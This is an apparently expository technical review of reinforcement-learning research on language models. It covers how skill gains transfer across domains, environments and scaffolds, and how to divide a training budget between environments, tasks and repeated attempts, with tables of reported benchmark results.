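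In the science column, mathematics training raised the model's GPQA score from 10% to 19.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model that scores 10% must often be failing to give an answer the grader can read. Since the score after training is still below guessing, the gain probably comes from better answer formatting and is weak evidence of better science skills.

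The mathematics column has a similar problem. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same untrained model at 71.6% on MATH-500, higher than any trained copy in the table. Prompts and scoring methods evidently make a large difference. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, and that training cut its reasoning errors from 26.6% of problems to about 20%. Training therefore does improve reasoning, but the gain may be closer to 6 or 7 points than to 20.

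Some models also improve when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had memorized the test. When shown the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards helped consistently on a new test that Qwen could not have memorized.

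Memorization may not fully explain the effect. *Mirage or Method?* found no sign of leaked tests for some reasoning problems on which models were already strong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2, one of which had a short period of additional pretraining. Both learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards, but the results differed, so the effect depends partly on what a model has already learned.

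All this weakens the evidence for transfer into mathematics. If a Qwen model gets better at mathematics after practising logic puzzles, it might have improved under nearly any reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, checked for this by training a copy with meaningless rewards to see whether its test scores would rise anyway. The finding that mathematics training did not improve a model's logic score is harder to dismiss, because the same model reached 97.7% on that test once it trained on logic tasks.

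### Law, medicine and other subjects that depend on knowledge

Most commercial work depends on specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 short-answer questions from the web, in subjects from physics to finance and history. They trained some models on the whole collection and others on only its mathematics questions.

| Model and test | Before training | Mathematics only | All subjects |
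|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | 47.7% | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, SuperGPQA | 26.7% | 29.8% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | 53.3% | 64.8% | 66.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, SuperGPQA | 30.7% | 35.6% | 39.5% |

On MMLU-Pro, training on mathematics alone produced more than 80% of the gain from training on all subjects. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, it produced about 40% of the gain for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. MMLU-Pro includes mathematics, physics and engineering, so part of the gain on it hardly counts as transfer. Even training on all subjects raised the smaller model's score much more on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions (16.6 points) than on its law questions (6.6 points).

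Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 published models with the versions their developers had started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains that the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Three models account for the average fall. They lost between 23 and 28 points outside their domains, while the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points there. Eight of the 18 also got worse in their own domains, so some of the training was poor.

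Their controlled experiment is better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. Mathematics training also improved coding, but both mathematics and code training lowered scores on law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The knowledge-trained copy got better at mathematics and worse at the knowledge tests. Poor transfer is therefore not the only problem, since training on 40,000 questions of roughly the right kind didn't help either. Hu and colleagues suggest that law and medicine have no common pattern of reasoning to learn. Another possible reason is that such a small model stores few facts and reinforcement learning does little to add more.

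Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found more transfer in a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and another to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems:

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
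| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but imitation damaged other skills. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choice much less than imitation did. This makes sense because in reinforcement learning the model practises on its own attempts instead of copying another model's style. Several experiments on generated environments described earlier used imitation, so they may understate how far gains from reinforcement learning would spread to other skills.

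Here, too, the gains were smaller in subjects further from mathematics, with 15 points in science but under 3 in medicine. The jump in CoQA scores probably reflects answer formats, since a model of this size should be able to answer far more than 10% of simple questions about a passage.

The two experiments may disagree because they started at different stages. Huan and colleagues used a base model, which still had easy general gains to make. The controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned from many of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so further mathematics training had less ability left to bring out. But the starting point can't fully explain the difference. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on a Llama model that already followed instructions, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere.

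### Learning mathematics from conversation

Transfer can also run in the other direction. Yin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same method. They rewarded one copy for correct answers to mathematics problems. They rewarded another for its answers to ordinary chat requests, as scored by a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer.

The chat-trained copy scored nearly as well as the mathematics-trained copy on MATH-500 (79.2% against 79.8%). Their scores were also close on HumanEval, a test of short programs, at 82.3% and 82.9%. Mathematics training gave a small advantage only on the harder AIME problems (14.3% against 11.7%). But on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, the untrained model scored 4.3%, the mathematics-trained copy 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%. The judge might favor some of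 the same kinds of answers as the model that gave the rewards. A second judge gave both copies lower scores but ranked them in the same order.

A thousand chat prompts were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and all of it in short programs, while conversation kept improving up to 5,000 prompts. The larger sets also received more training steps, so the extra prompts may not account for all of the further improvement. If this pattern holds more widely, a developer can bring out a model's general reasoning with a small number of tasks of almost any kind, and a hundred thousand extra mathematics problems would do little for open-ended work, where graders are harder to build.

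### Practice with a computer

None of these experiments shows whether a model can transfer its skill with tools. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this using a method called LLM-in-Sandbox, in which the model works in a container where it can run commands, edit files and install software. In the main experiment, the model trained by answering general questions about documents that it had to find among other files. A comparison copy also trained on general questions, but it read the documents in its prompt and had no computer.

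The 4-billion-parameter model at first scored lower on mathematics with a computer (32.5%) than without one (46.0%). It used the computer aimlessly, taking an average of 23.7 turns per task. Text-only training left its score with the computer almost unchanged at 33.1%. Training in the container raised that score to 53.3% and cut the average to 7 turns. Most of that gain must come from learning to use the computer, because the model's score without one rose only to 51.0%.

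The smaller gain without the computer may reflect better habits, such as checking its work. After training, the model's answers contained an average of 37 phrases such as "let's verify", up from 20. But a coding model with 30 billion parameters also improved at mathematics without the computer, from 26.0% to 29.8%, even though its count of such phrases hardly changed. That model already used computers well, and training in the container did little to improve most of its scores there.

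The choice of tasks mattered too. These are the smaller model's scores with a computer after training on different tasks in the container:

| Training tasks | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Following instructions | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 25.6% | 49.3% | 29.0% | 11.2% |
| Mathematics | 51.0% | 31.4% | 60.0% | 37.0% | 15.2% |
| Software engineering | 36.5% | 21.2% | 47.8% | 33.0% | 17.4% |
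| General questions about files | 53.3% | 30.3% | 63.3% | 38.7% | 12.8% |

Software engineering tasks helped most with bug fixing, but did little for mathematics and slightly lowered the physics and chemistry scores. The general questions had the opposite effect. They also take far fewer resources to build, because they all share one container of about 1.1 gigabytes instead of needing a separate installation for each project. The general questions can therefore teach a weak model basic computer use, but the model needs practice on software engineering tasks to learn bug fixing. The next section covers whether practice in one interactive environment helps in others.

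### When one domain harms another

Training on one domain can make a model worse at another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, and its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave a logic score of 63.8%, compared with 95.4% when all three were mixed from the start.

Training on harder tasks can do more damage to skills in other fields. In the Guru experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared a mathematics set of mixed difficulty with one from which they had filtered out most of the easy problems. The harder set gave a better AIME score (21.7% against 15.8%) but a worse HumanEval score (73.1% against 82.3%). Developers who save computing power by dropping tasks a model has already mastered may therefore weaken the model in other fields.

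Mixing domains reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In the Guru experiments, a model trained on all six domains at once did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, or better. The mixed model trained on the same 3,000 tasks as each single-domain model, plus 15,000 from the other five domains, so the extra tasks did no obvious harm. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also found a small net benefit. Compared with training on mathematics alone, mixed training improved accuracy on 16 of 30 competition problems and reduced it on 11. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), however, a model trained on four domains together did clearly worse than separately trained copies in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. Leaving a domain out of the mixture can do more harm. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics and puzzles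 together raised the average mathematics score by 27 points but lowered the average code score by 23.

Commercial developers have adjusted their training accordingly. NVIDIA used to train its models on different kinds of task in separate stages, but it trained the models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) on all of them at once. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the mixture helps keep a model from getting worse at individual tasks, though software engineering still has its own stage because the attempts take so long. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes limiting multiple-choice questions to 9% of one training mixture and 4% of another, because too many could make a model worse at following instructions. A developer therefore needs tasks for every skill it wants a model to keep, as well as for those it wants to improve.

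### From small open models to the leading ones

In these experiments, general reasoning and the tendency to give a gradable answer transferred most easily, mainly to subjects that were common in the pretraining data. Performance on unfamiliar puzzles, specialist knowledge and open-ended conversation improved much less. But the controlled comparisons used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many of them base models, and most of the tests were short questions.

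These results probably overstate how much further training on mathematics and code would improve a leading developer's models in other fields. Those models have already had a great deal of such training, so they have presumably made the general gains that a small base model gets from its first few thousand tasks. Hu and colleagues also found that as models got larger, gains grew more in the training domain than outside it.

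On the other hand, larger models contain more knowledge of law and medicine, so better reasoning might help them more in those fields than it would help smaller models. Long tasks also give a model more chances to benefit from checking its work, and tests made of short questions hardly measure that benefit.

Developers pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a single expert-written task when mathematics problems cost almost nothing. This is indirect evidence that training on mathematics and code doesn't improve everything else enough, since developers would otherwise have little reason to buy such tasks. Their spending doesn't show how many they need, though, because a modest number in each field might be enough to teach a model to apply reasoning skills it already has.

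## Whether more environments make agents generalize better

A developer could train a model in as many different environments as possible, hoping that practice in hundreds of them will prepare it for a new one, rather than rely on practice in mathematics and code to carry over to other work. If training in varied environments works, a shortage of environments would limit training even when tasks are plentiful.

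### What a fair test needs

To test whether more environments improve generalization, a researcher would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, keeping the total number of tasks and amount of computing the same, and then test every copy in environments that none of them had seen. If the copies trained on more environments also got more tasks or computing, those might explain their better scores. But when the totals are fixed, the copy trained on the most environments gets the least practice in each.

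Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, come closest to this design. They drew training sets of increasing size from a pool of visual environments, trained each copy of the model on 7,680 tasks in total, and tested on 30 environments not used in training. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, ran a similar test on text puzzles, and Zhu and colleagues say they took their rule of equal computing power from that paper. Sancaktar and colleagues also fixed the number of tasks, but they compared just two settings, one environment and four, and tested on standard benchmarks. *Agent-World* and *EnvFactory* report how scores change with the number of environments but not whether the number of tasks stayed the same.

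### Four hundred kinds of puzzle

Each environment in *RLVE* uses code to generate problems of one type, such as sorting a list or completing a sudoku, and to check the answers. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand, adapting many from programming competitions. Contestants would normally write code to solve these competition problems, but the model has to work out the answer without running code. The environment can run a solution program to check it.

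Some environments don't need a solution program. A generator can create an integration problem by differentiating a function and giving the model the derivative to integrate. It can create a sudoku by removing numbers from a completed grid, then check the model's answer against the rules. Programs like these can generate an unlimited number of problems, including ones that nobody has solved.

*RLVE* also adjusts the difficulty. Every environment starts with its easiest problems, and once the model succeeds on at least 90% of its attempts at the hardest level so far, the software adds a harder level. It eventually drops the easiest levels. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the difficulty instead, the model either ran out of useful problems early or wasted many attempts on problems of the wrong difficulty.

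Researchers trained models on up to 256 environments and tested them on 50 others, with 50 problems for each. Training on more environments consistently improved results on the 50 that the models had not seen.

Another experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already used more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and was improving little. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. This is good evidence that new tasks can restart progress when a model has little left to gain from its old ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the new tasks also adjusted their difficulty to the model's ability and the old ones did not.

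In these environments, the model has no tools and doesn't take a series of actions. The tasks are closer to mathematics exercises than to work on an office computer, so the result needs to be tested on agents.

### Tool use and code

*Agent-World* has 1,978 environments, each consisting of a database and a set of tools. An AI agent searched the web for real data on each environment's theme, and a coding agent wrote the tools. The developers trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

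The rise from 18.4% probably overstates the effect of variety. That figure matches the original Qwen3-8B's scores before training. *Agent-World*'s models normally begin by imitating 40,000 example attempts, so part of the gain may come from learning to use tools at all. A single web search test, where scores rose from 7% to 47%, also accounts for about half of the total rise. The increase between 10 and 500 environments is better evidence, though some of it could still come from extra tasks.

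*EnvFactory* compares 50, 75 and 85 environments. Scores on a test of multi-step tool use rose with each increase, but rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The developers interpret this as diminishing returns, though the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10.

Their comparison with two other collections, EnvScaler and Agent World Model, is more informative. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

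| Training collection | Environments | Tasks | Multi-step tool use | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 24.1 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 29.6 |
| *EnvFactory* | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 30.8 |

The smallest collection gave the best results, and the one with the most environments gave the worst. This shows that a buyer can't judge a collection by counting its environments. It doesn't show that fewer environments are better, because the collections also differ in training method and the comparison comes from *EnvFactory*'s own developers. Extra environments also helped only a little in *CUA-Gym*'s imitation experiment.

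Sancaktar and colleagues did keep the number of tasks fixed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 generated problems that all asked for a program. They trained another on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The second copy did clearly better on mathematics, which neither had trained on. On competition programming, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single try but more likely to succeed at least once in ten tries.

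Training on 20,000 problems from the four environments also gave better mathematics results than training on 25,000 real programming problems, for both Qwen and a Llama model. Here, variety made up for having fewer tasks and none written by people. However, two of the added environments involve tracing a program by hand, which is much like arithmetic, so four other environments might have helped mathematics less.

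### When extra environments made a visual agent worse

Zhu and colleagues pooled 200 environments that present their state as an image, including mazes, card games, sudokus and logic circuits. They held back 30 and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on increasingly large sets of the rest. When they added environments but kept the total number of tasks fixed, performance rose and fell without improving steadily.

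This might have happened because each environment got fewer tasks. Each of 20 environments gets 384 of the 7,680 tasks, but each of 160 gets 48. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 256 tasks per environment, so the total grew with the number of environments. Success on the 30 unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Success on environments the model had trained in also fell, from 66.3% with 40 to 42.1% with 160. Having fewer tasks per environment can't explain these declines.

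The experiment still does not rule out other explanations. Every larger set contained the smaller ones, so a few harmful environments added after the sixtieth could have lowered all the later scores. The run with 160 environments was also the longest, and long reinforcement learning runs sometimes become unstable for reasons unrelated to variety.

### Measuring conflict between environments

Researchers call it **negative transfer** when training on one thing makes a model worse at another. Zhu and colleagues looked for a cause in the weight changes that each environment calls for. After a batch of attempts in environment i, the training software calculates a gradient, gᵢ, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to every weight. They compared the gradients from two environments by their cosine similarity:

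similarity = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|)

A value of 1 means that both environments push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that the two changes are unrelated. At −1 the changes are exactly opposed, so a small step that improves the model in one environment should make it worse in the other.

They used this measure to choose a smaller training set. GPT-5 broke 40 attempts in each environment into the abilities they required, such as identifying where a target is. This produced a list of 72 core abilities. The selection software then added environments one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of:

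gain = new abilities covered − similarity to the closest environment already chosen − worst conflict with an environment already chosen

The similarity term compares the abilities that two environments require, and the conflict term is zero unless the gradients point in opposing directions. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities. These are the results in the unseen environments, some of which need a single answer and others a series of actions:

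| Training environments | Tasks | Single-answer success | Multi-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 picked at random within human-made categories | 7,680 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 | 7,680 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 | 43,520 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 chosen for coverage and low conflict | 7,680 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

(These scores are well below the 36.4% reported earlier for the same unseen environments, and the paper doesn't explain why, so comparisons are safe only within each experiment.)

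The chosen 30 environments beat the full pool even when the full pool had almost six times as many tasks. On single-answer environments the margin was only half a point, so the other 140 environments, with nearly 36,000 extra tasks, did little harm there but brought no benefit. A developer who had bought them would have wasted money and computing power.

The conflict term seems to matter, because without it the software chose 34 environments and the multi-step score fell to 6.8. Choosing the environments whose written descriptions differed most gave a score of only 8.3, so environments with different descriptions don't necessarily train different abilities. The same 30 selected environments also beat a random 30 when Zhu and colleagues trained a model from another family. However, the list of abilities came from all 200 environments, including the 30 used for testing, which may have helped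 the selection a little.

### Transfer among five environments

None of this shows which environments help or harm which others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine. In TextCraft the agent crafts items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores described in text, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid. These are the scores for a model with 7 billion parameters:

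| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the score there by an average of about 41 points, but raised scores in the other environments by an average of only 3.44 points. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the averages were about 51 and 3.32 points, so in both cases the gain was more than ten times larger in the training environment.

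The individual results behind these averages vary widely. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by more than 18 points, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score by about the same amount. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so this explanation can't be complete.

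Adding a second environment could also help or harm. A model trained only in WebShop gained about 7 points in TextCraft, while models trained in WebShop and then in one other environment gained 10 to 16. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Order also mattered, even with the same number of environments. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

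Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for the properties of a training environment that help an agent do well in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) or Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid). The model did better in SciWorld after training in Sokoban than after training in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar actions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task requires, which mattered more than realism or similar wording.

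Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so they tested part of it directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent sees, without changing the tasks, and performance in other environments consistently improved. If this holds for larger models, developers could train agents that generalize better from the environments they already own, at almost no cost.

### Changing the scaffold instead

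A developer can also vary the scaffold, the software that links the model to the environment, while keeping the tasks the same. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided the scaffold into five parts: the general instructions, the names and formats of the tools, the format of returned results, the handling of long histories, and the working procedure. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds.

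Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of these combinations. Every pair of versions from two different parts appears together in exactly two of the 18, so no version appears mainly with one other version. All the runs had the same training budget and drew on the same collection of 13,500 office-style tasks. They then tested the models on 18 unfamiliar combinations and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent software, which they had not used in training.

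A 4-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO averaged about 28.6% on three benchmarks in Claude Code after training with a single scaffold and 37.2% after training with 18. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged about 35.4% and 41.2%, respectively. On one of the benchmarks, the larger model trained with 18 scaffolds scored only 0.19 points lower than its single-scaffold copy when both used the scaffold on which that copy had trained.

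As with visual environments, the choice of scaffolds mattered more than the number. Training on all 243 gave worse results than training on the selected 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in one of the tests. Three scaffolds that together covered every version of every part did about as well as 18 random ones on most measures.

This kind of variety is easy to produce, since 15 component versions can be combined into 243 scaffolds. But it teaches a model to do familiar work through unfamiliar software, so a model that has never practised accounting won't learn it from new tool names.

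### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each project counts as a different environment. In *EnvFactory*, a new environment brings new tools and data, but the model calls the tools in the same standard way. The benchmarks also use tool calls, so the model can reuse most of what it learns. Xi and colleagues' environments differ in what the agent sees and which actions it can take, so less carries over. The visual pool ranges from poker to counting the trees in a network, and practice at one may help little with the other.

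Training one model on several environments seems to be harder with images than with text. Zhu and colleagues made text and image versions of the same six environments and compared one model trained on all six with six models trained on one each. The mixed model's average score was 1.3% lower with text (69.5 against 70.4) and 10.7% lower with images (43.2 against 48.4). If each run had the usual 7,680 tasks, the mixed model trained on only a sixth as many tasks in each environment, but this was the case with both text and images.

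The evidence for harmful transfer between pairs of these environments is weaker. Training in one environment lowered the score in another in 9 of 30 cases with images, by at most 2.9 points, and in 6 cases with text, by up to 5.5 points. A small sudoku accounted for almost half of the total loss from mixing image environments. Difficulty reading the images may be a bigger problem than conflict between environments. When Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained model a text description along with each image, its success rate on single-answer environments rose from 13.5% to 29.4%.

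Difficulty could also explain why *RLVE* gave steadier gains. It starts every environment with easy problems, so the model has a chance of solving some in each. A large pool of visual environments probably contains many that the model almost never solves. Zhu and colleagues tried *RLVE*'s method of adjusting difficulty on the 30 environments they had chosen, and it raised the multi-step score from 12.2 to 13.7. They didn't try it on all 170, where it might have helped more.

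Redundancy is the most likely reason for the levelling off in *Agent-World*. The thousandth environment probably resembles some of the first 500, so it adds tasks but few new skills.

Both the good and the bad results came from models with a few billion parameters, so model size doesn't fully explain the difference. Some evidence suggests that larger models tolerate mixing environments better. In the fixed-budget test, training on all 170 visual environments lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's multi-step score on unseen environments from 9.5 to 8.3, but raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 11.2 to 12.5. The leading developers' models are much larger than either, so they may learn from hundreds of environments that would interfere with one another in a small model. But they have already been trained on far more kinds of work, which makes it harder to find an environment that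 teaches them something new.

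## Dividing a budget between environments, tasks and repeated attempts

A developer with a fixed budget can build more environments, write more tasks for existing environments, or have the model make more attempts at each task. In October 2026, He et al. published an attempt to measure the value of each option and derive a spending rule from it. No independent test of their results seems to have appeared yet.

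### What doubling each quantity is worth

They count distinct environments by the strict rule described earlier, under which a new bug report in the same repository is only a new task. They count distinct tasks after removing near-duplicates. They also count the average number of attempts at each task in each environment where it appears. (One task can appear in several environments. A model might solve the same mathematics problem with a Python tool that remembers variables between steps and with one that forgets them.)

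They convert the success rate on test tasks into a loss, using the natural logarithm:

loss = −log(success rate)

A success rate of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69 and 100% gives 0. They then assume that increasing any one quantity, D, reduces the loss along a power law:

loss = K × D^(−α) + remaining loss

The first term is the part of the loss that increasing D can remove. K sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows. Doubling D multiplies this term by 2^(−α).

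In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved mathematics problems with Python. He and colleagues varied each quantity 32-fold while holding the other two at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts per task. Runs with more environments or more tasks still made about two million attempts in total. This avoids a problem in several of the environment experiments described earlier. Runs with more attempts per task used more computing power, and correcting for that lowered the exponent for attempts from 0.11 to 0.07 or 0.08.

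| Doubling | Exponent | Cut in its own loss term | Gain in success that the published constants imply | Gain in preliminary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments, 256 to 512 | 0.41 | 25% | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Tasks, 10,240 to 20,480 | 0.26 | 16% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Attempts, 8 to 16 | 0.11 | 7% | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |

The exponents had the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and kind of work that He and colleagues tried, including runs on a Llama model. The exponents' values varied, so the researchers claim only that the order is consistent.

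The gain from doubling tasks or attempts depends on both the exponent of its term and how much of the loss that term accounts for, so a higher exponent doesn't always mean a larger gain. With the published constants, doubling attempts at these settings reduces the loss more than doubling tasks, because the task term is already small.

The preliminary runs in the last column, which He and colleagues used to choose the fixed values for the main experiment, are harder to explain. In these runs, doubling the environments added only 0.3 points, about a ninth of what the constants imply. Yet in the main results the loss still falls steeply between 256 and 384 environments. The two findings can't both be right for the same setup, so the size of the environment effect is much less certain than the narrow error bars suggest.

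### Many tasks in few environments

Adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments, because tasks drawn from a few environments all use the same few sets of tools and produce the same kinds of feedback. Once the model has learned to handle those, another task mostly repeats what it has already practiced.

This probably matters most for very small pools. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment around 64 environments, 2,560 tasks and 2 attempts, the exponent for tasks fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

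A similar plateau appears in *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system that keeps generating coding tasks from a fixed set of repositories. The model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified after three rounds and 52.0% after five, by which point progress had nearly stopped. The paper attributes the slowdown to repetitive material from the fixed repositories. It didn't test this by adding repositories, so the model might also have been near its own limit.

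### New worlds and variants of old ones

Some new environments differ from existing ones much more than others do. He et al. use "world" to mean a repository, application or website with its own stored state. A structural variant keeps the world but changes how the agent works in it, for example by replacing the editing tool or the program that runs the tests.

| What is new | Example | Exponent |
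|---|---|---|
| Content only | Another starting state in the same environment | 0.07 |
| Structure | The same repository with a different test program | 0.28 |
| World | A repository that training had not included | 0.44 |

The mathematics experiment had only one world, a Python tool server, so its exponent of 0.41 applies only to structural variants. It can't be used to estimate the value of acquiring new repositories or applications.

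The best evidence on adding new worlds, rather than more variants of the same one, comes from runs that all used 64 environments and the same computing power. A model trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of coding tasks from unfamiliar repositories, compared with 26.1% for a model trained on 8 variants of each of 8 repositories. In a similar test with applications, success rose from 28.1% to 36.5%. Success on web tasks also rose, but the test used the same five sites as the training pool, so practice on those sites may explain some of the gain.

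Each doubling of the number of repositories, from one to eight, helped less, adding 4.4 points, then 2.8, then 0.9. Eight is also very few compared with *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, and these results can't show whether the last thousand repositories in a collection that size are worth having. The SWE-smith experiments by Yang and colleagues extend to 100 repositories and still show gains, but in models that learned by imitation.

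New environments matter less to a developer that needs an agent for one codebase. Yang and colleagues trained one model on 700 example solutions from the mathematics library SymPy and another on 700 from 100 repositories. The SymPy model solved 21.2% of a small set of SymPy bugs, compared with 13.6% for the other model, and did only slightly worse outside SymPy.

### What generated data is worth

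He and colleagues also estimated how much real data a generated environment, task or attempt can replace. They trained on mixtures of real and generated data, then used the power law to calculate how much real data alone would have given the same result. By this measure, 100 real environments plus 100 generated ones are equivalent to about 171 real ones. They also looked for the ratio of generated to real data at which success fell 5% below the result from real data alone.

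| | Value of a generated item, in an equal mixture | Generated-to-real ratio at which harm begins | Cost of generating one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 of a real one | 9.4 | $4.10 |
| Tasks | 0.54 | 3.4 | $0.18 |
| Attempts | 0.34 | 1.4 | $0.02 |

Their explanation is that some kinds of generated data are checked more than others. An environment is a program, so running it exposes many of its faults. A generated task is checked only by its grader, and model-written attempts tend to repeat the model's habits.

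He and colleagues describe holding the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio of generated to real environments also means less real data. At 9.4 to 1, only about 10% of the environments are real. The thresholds therefore indicate how little real data a mixture can contain. They don't show that adding generated environments would harm a developer that keeps all its real ones.

It is also doubtful whether the "real" data was real. For the mathematics setting, He and colleagues describe synthetic problems and a pool of 256 environments selected from 2,048 generated ones. If those served as the real data, the discounts compare one generator's output with another's, and don't measure how a generated copy of Slack compares with a carefully handmade one.

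The task results are also inconsistent. Success supposedly falls 5% below the real-only level at a ratio of 3.4, but doesn't fall to that level until 4.0. A falling curve would reach the real-only level first, so the task threshold is at best approximate.

### The spending rule and its test

He and colleagues combined the exponents, discounts and costs into a rule for dividing a budget, C, as it grows. Environments increase in proportion to C^0.34, tasks to C^0.27, attempts per task to C^0.13 and model size to C^0.26. A budget 32 times as large would mean about 3.2 times as many environments, 2.5 times as many tasks, 1.6 times as many attempts per task and a model 2.5 times as large.

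The rule was fitted on small budgets with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, then tested on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest of those budgets. The rule's allocation was 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts per task. With it, the model succeeded on 51.3% of the test problems, close to the predicted 51.7%. Putting almost the whole budget into attempts gave 42.9%, and a rule adapted from pretraining gave 47.3%. At the smallest budgets, the three approaches were within about one percentage point of one another.

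This is reasonable evidence against spending nearly the whole budget on repeated attempts, but weaker evidence that the rule finds the best division, because the main alternative was extreme. The attempts-only approach also keeps the model small by definition, so part of the 8.4-point gap may come from model size.

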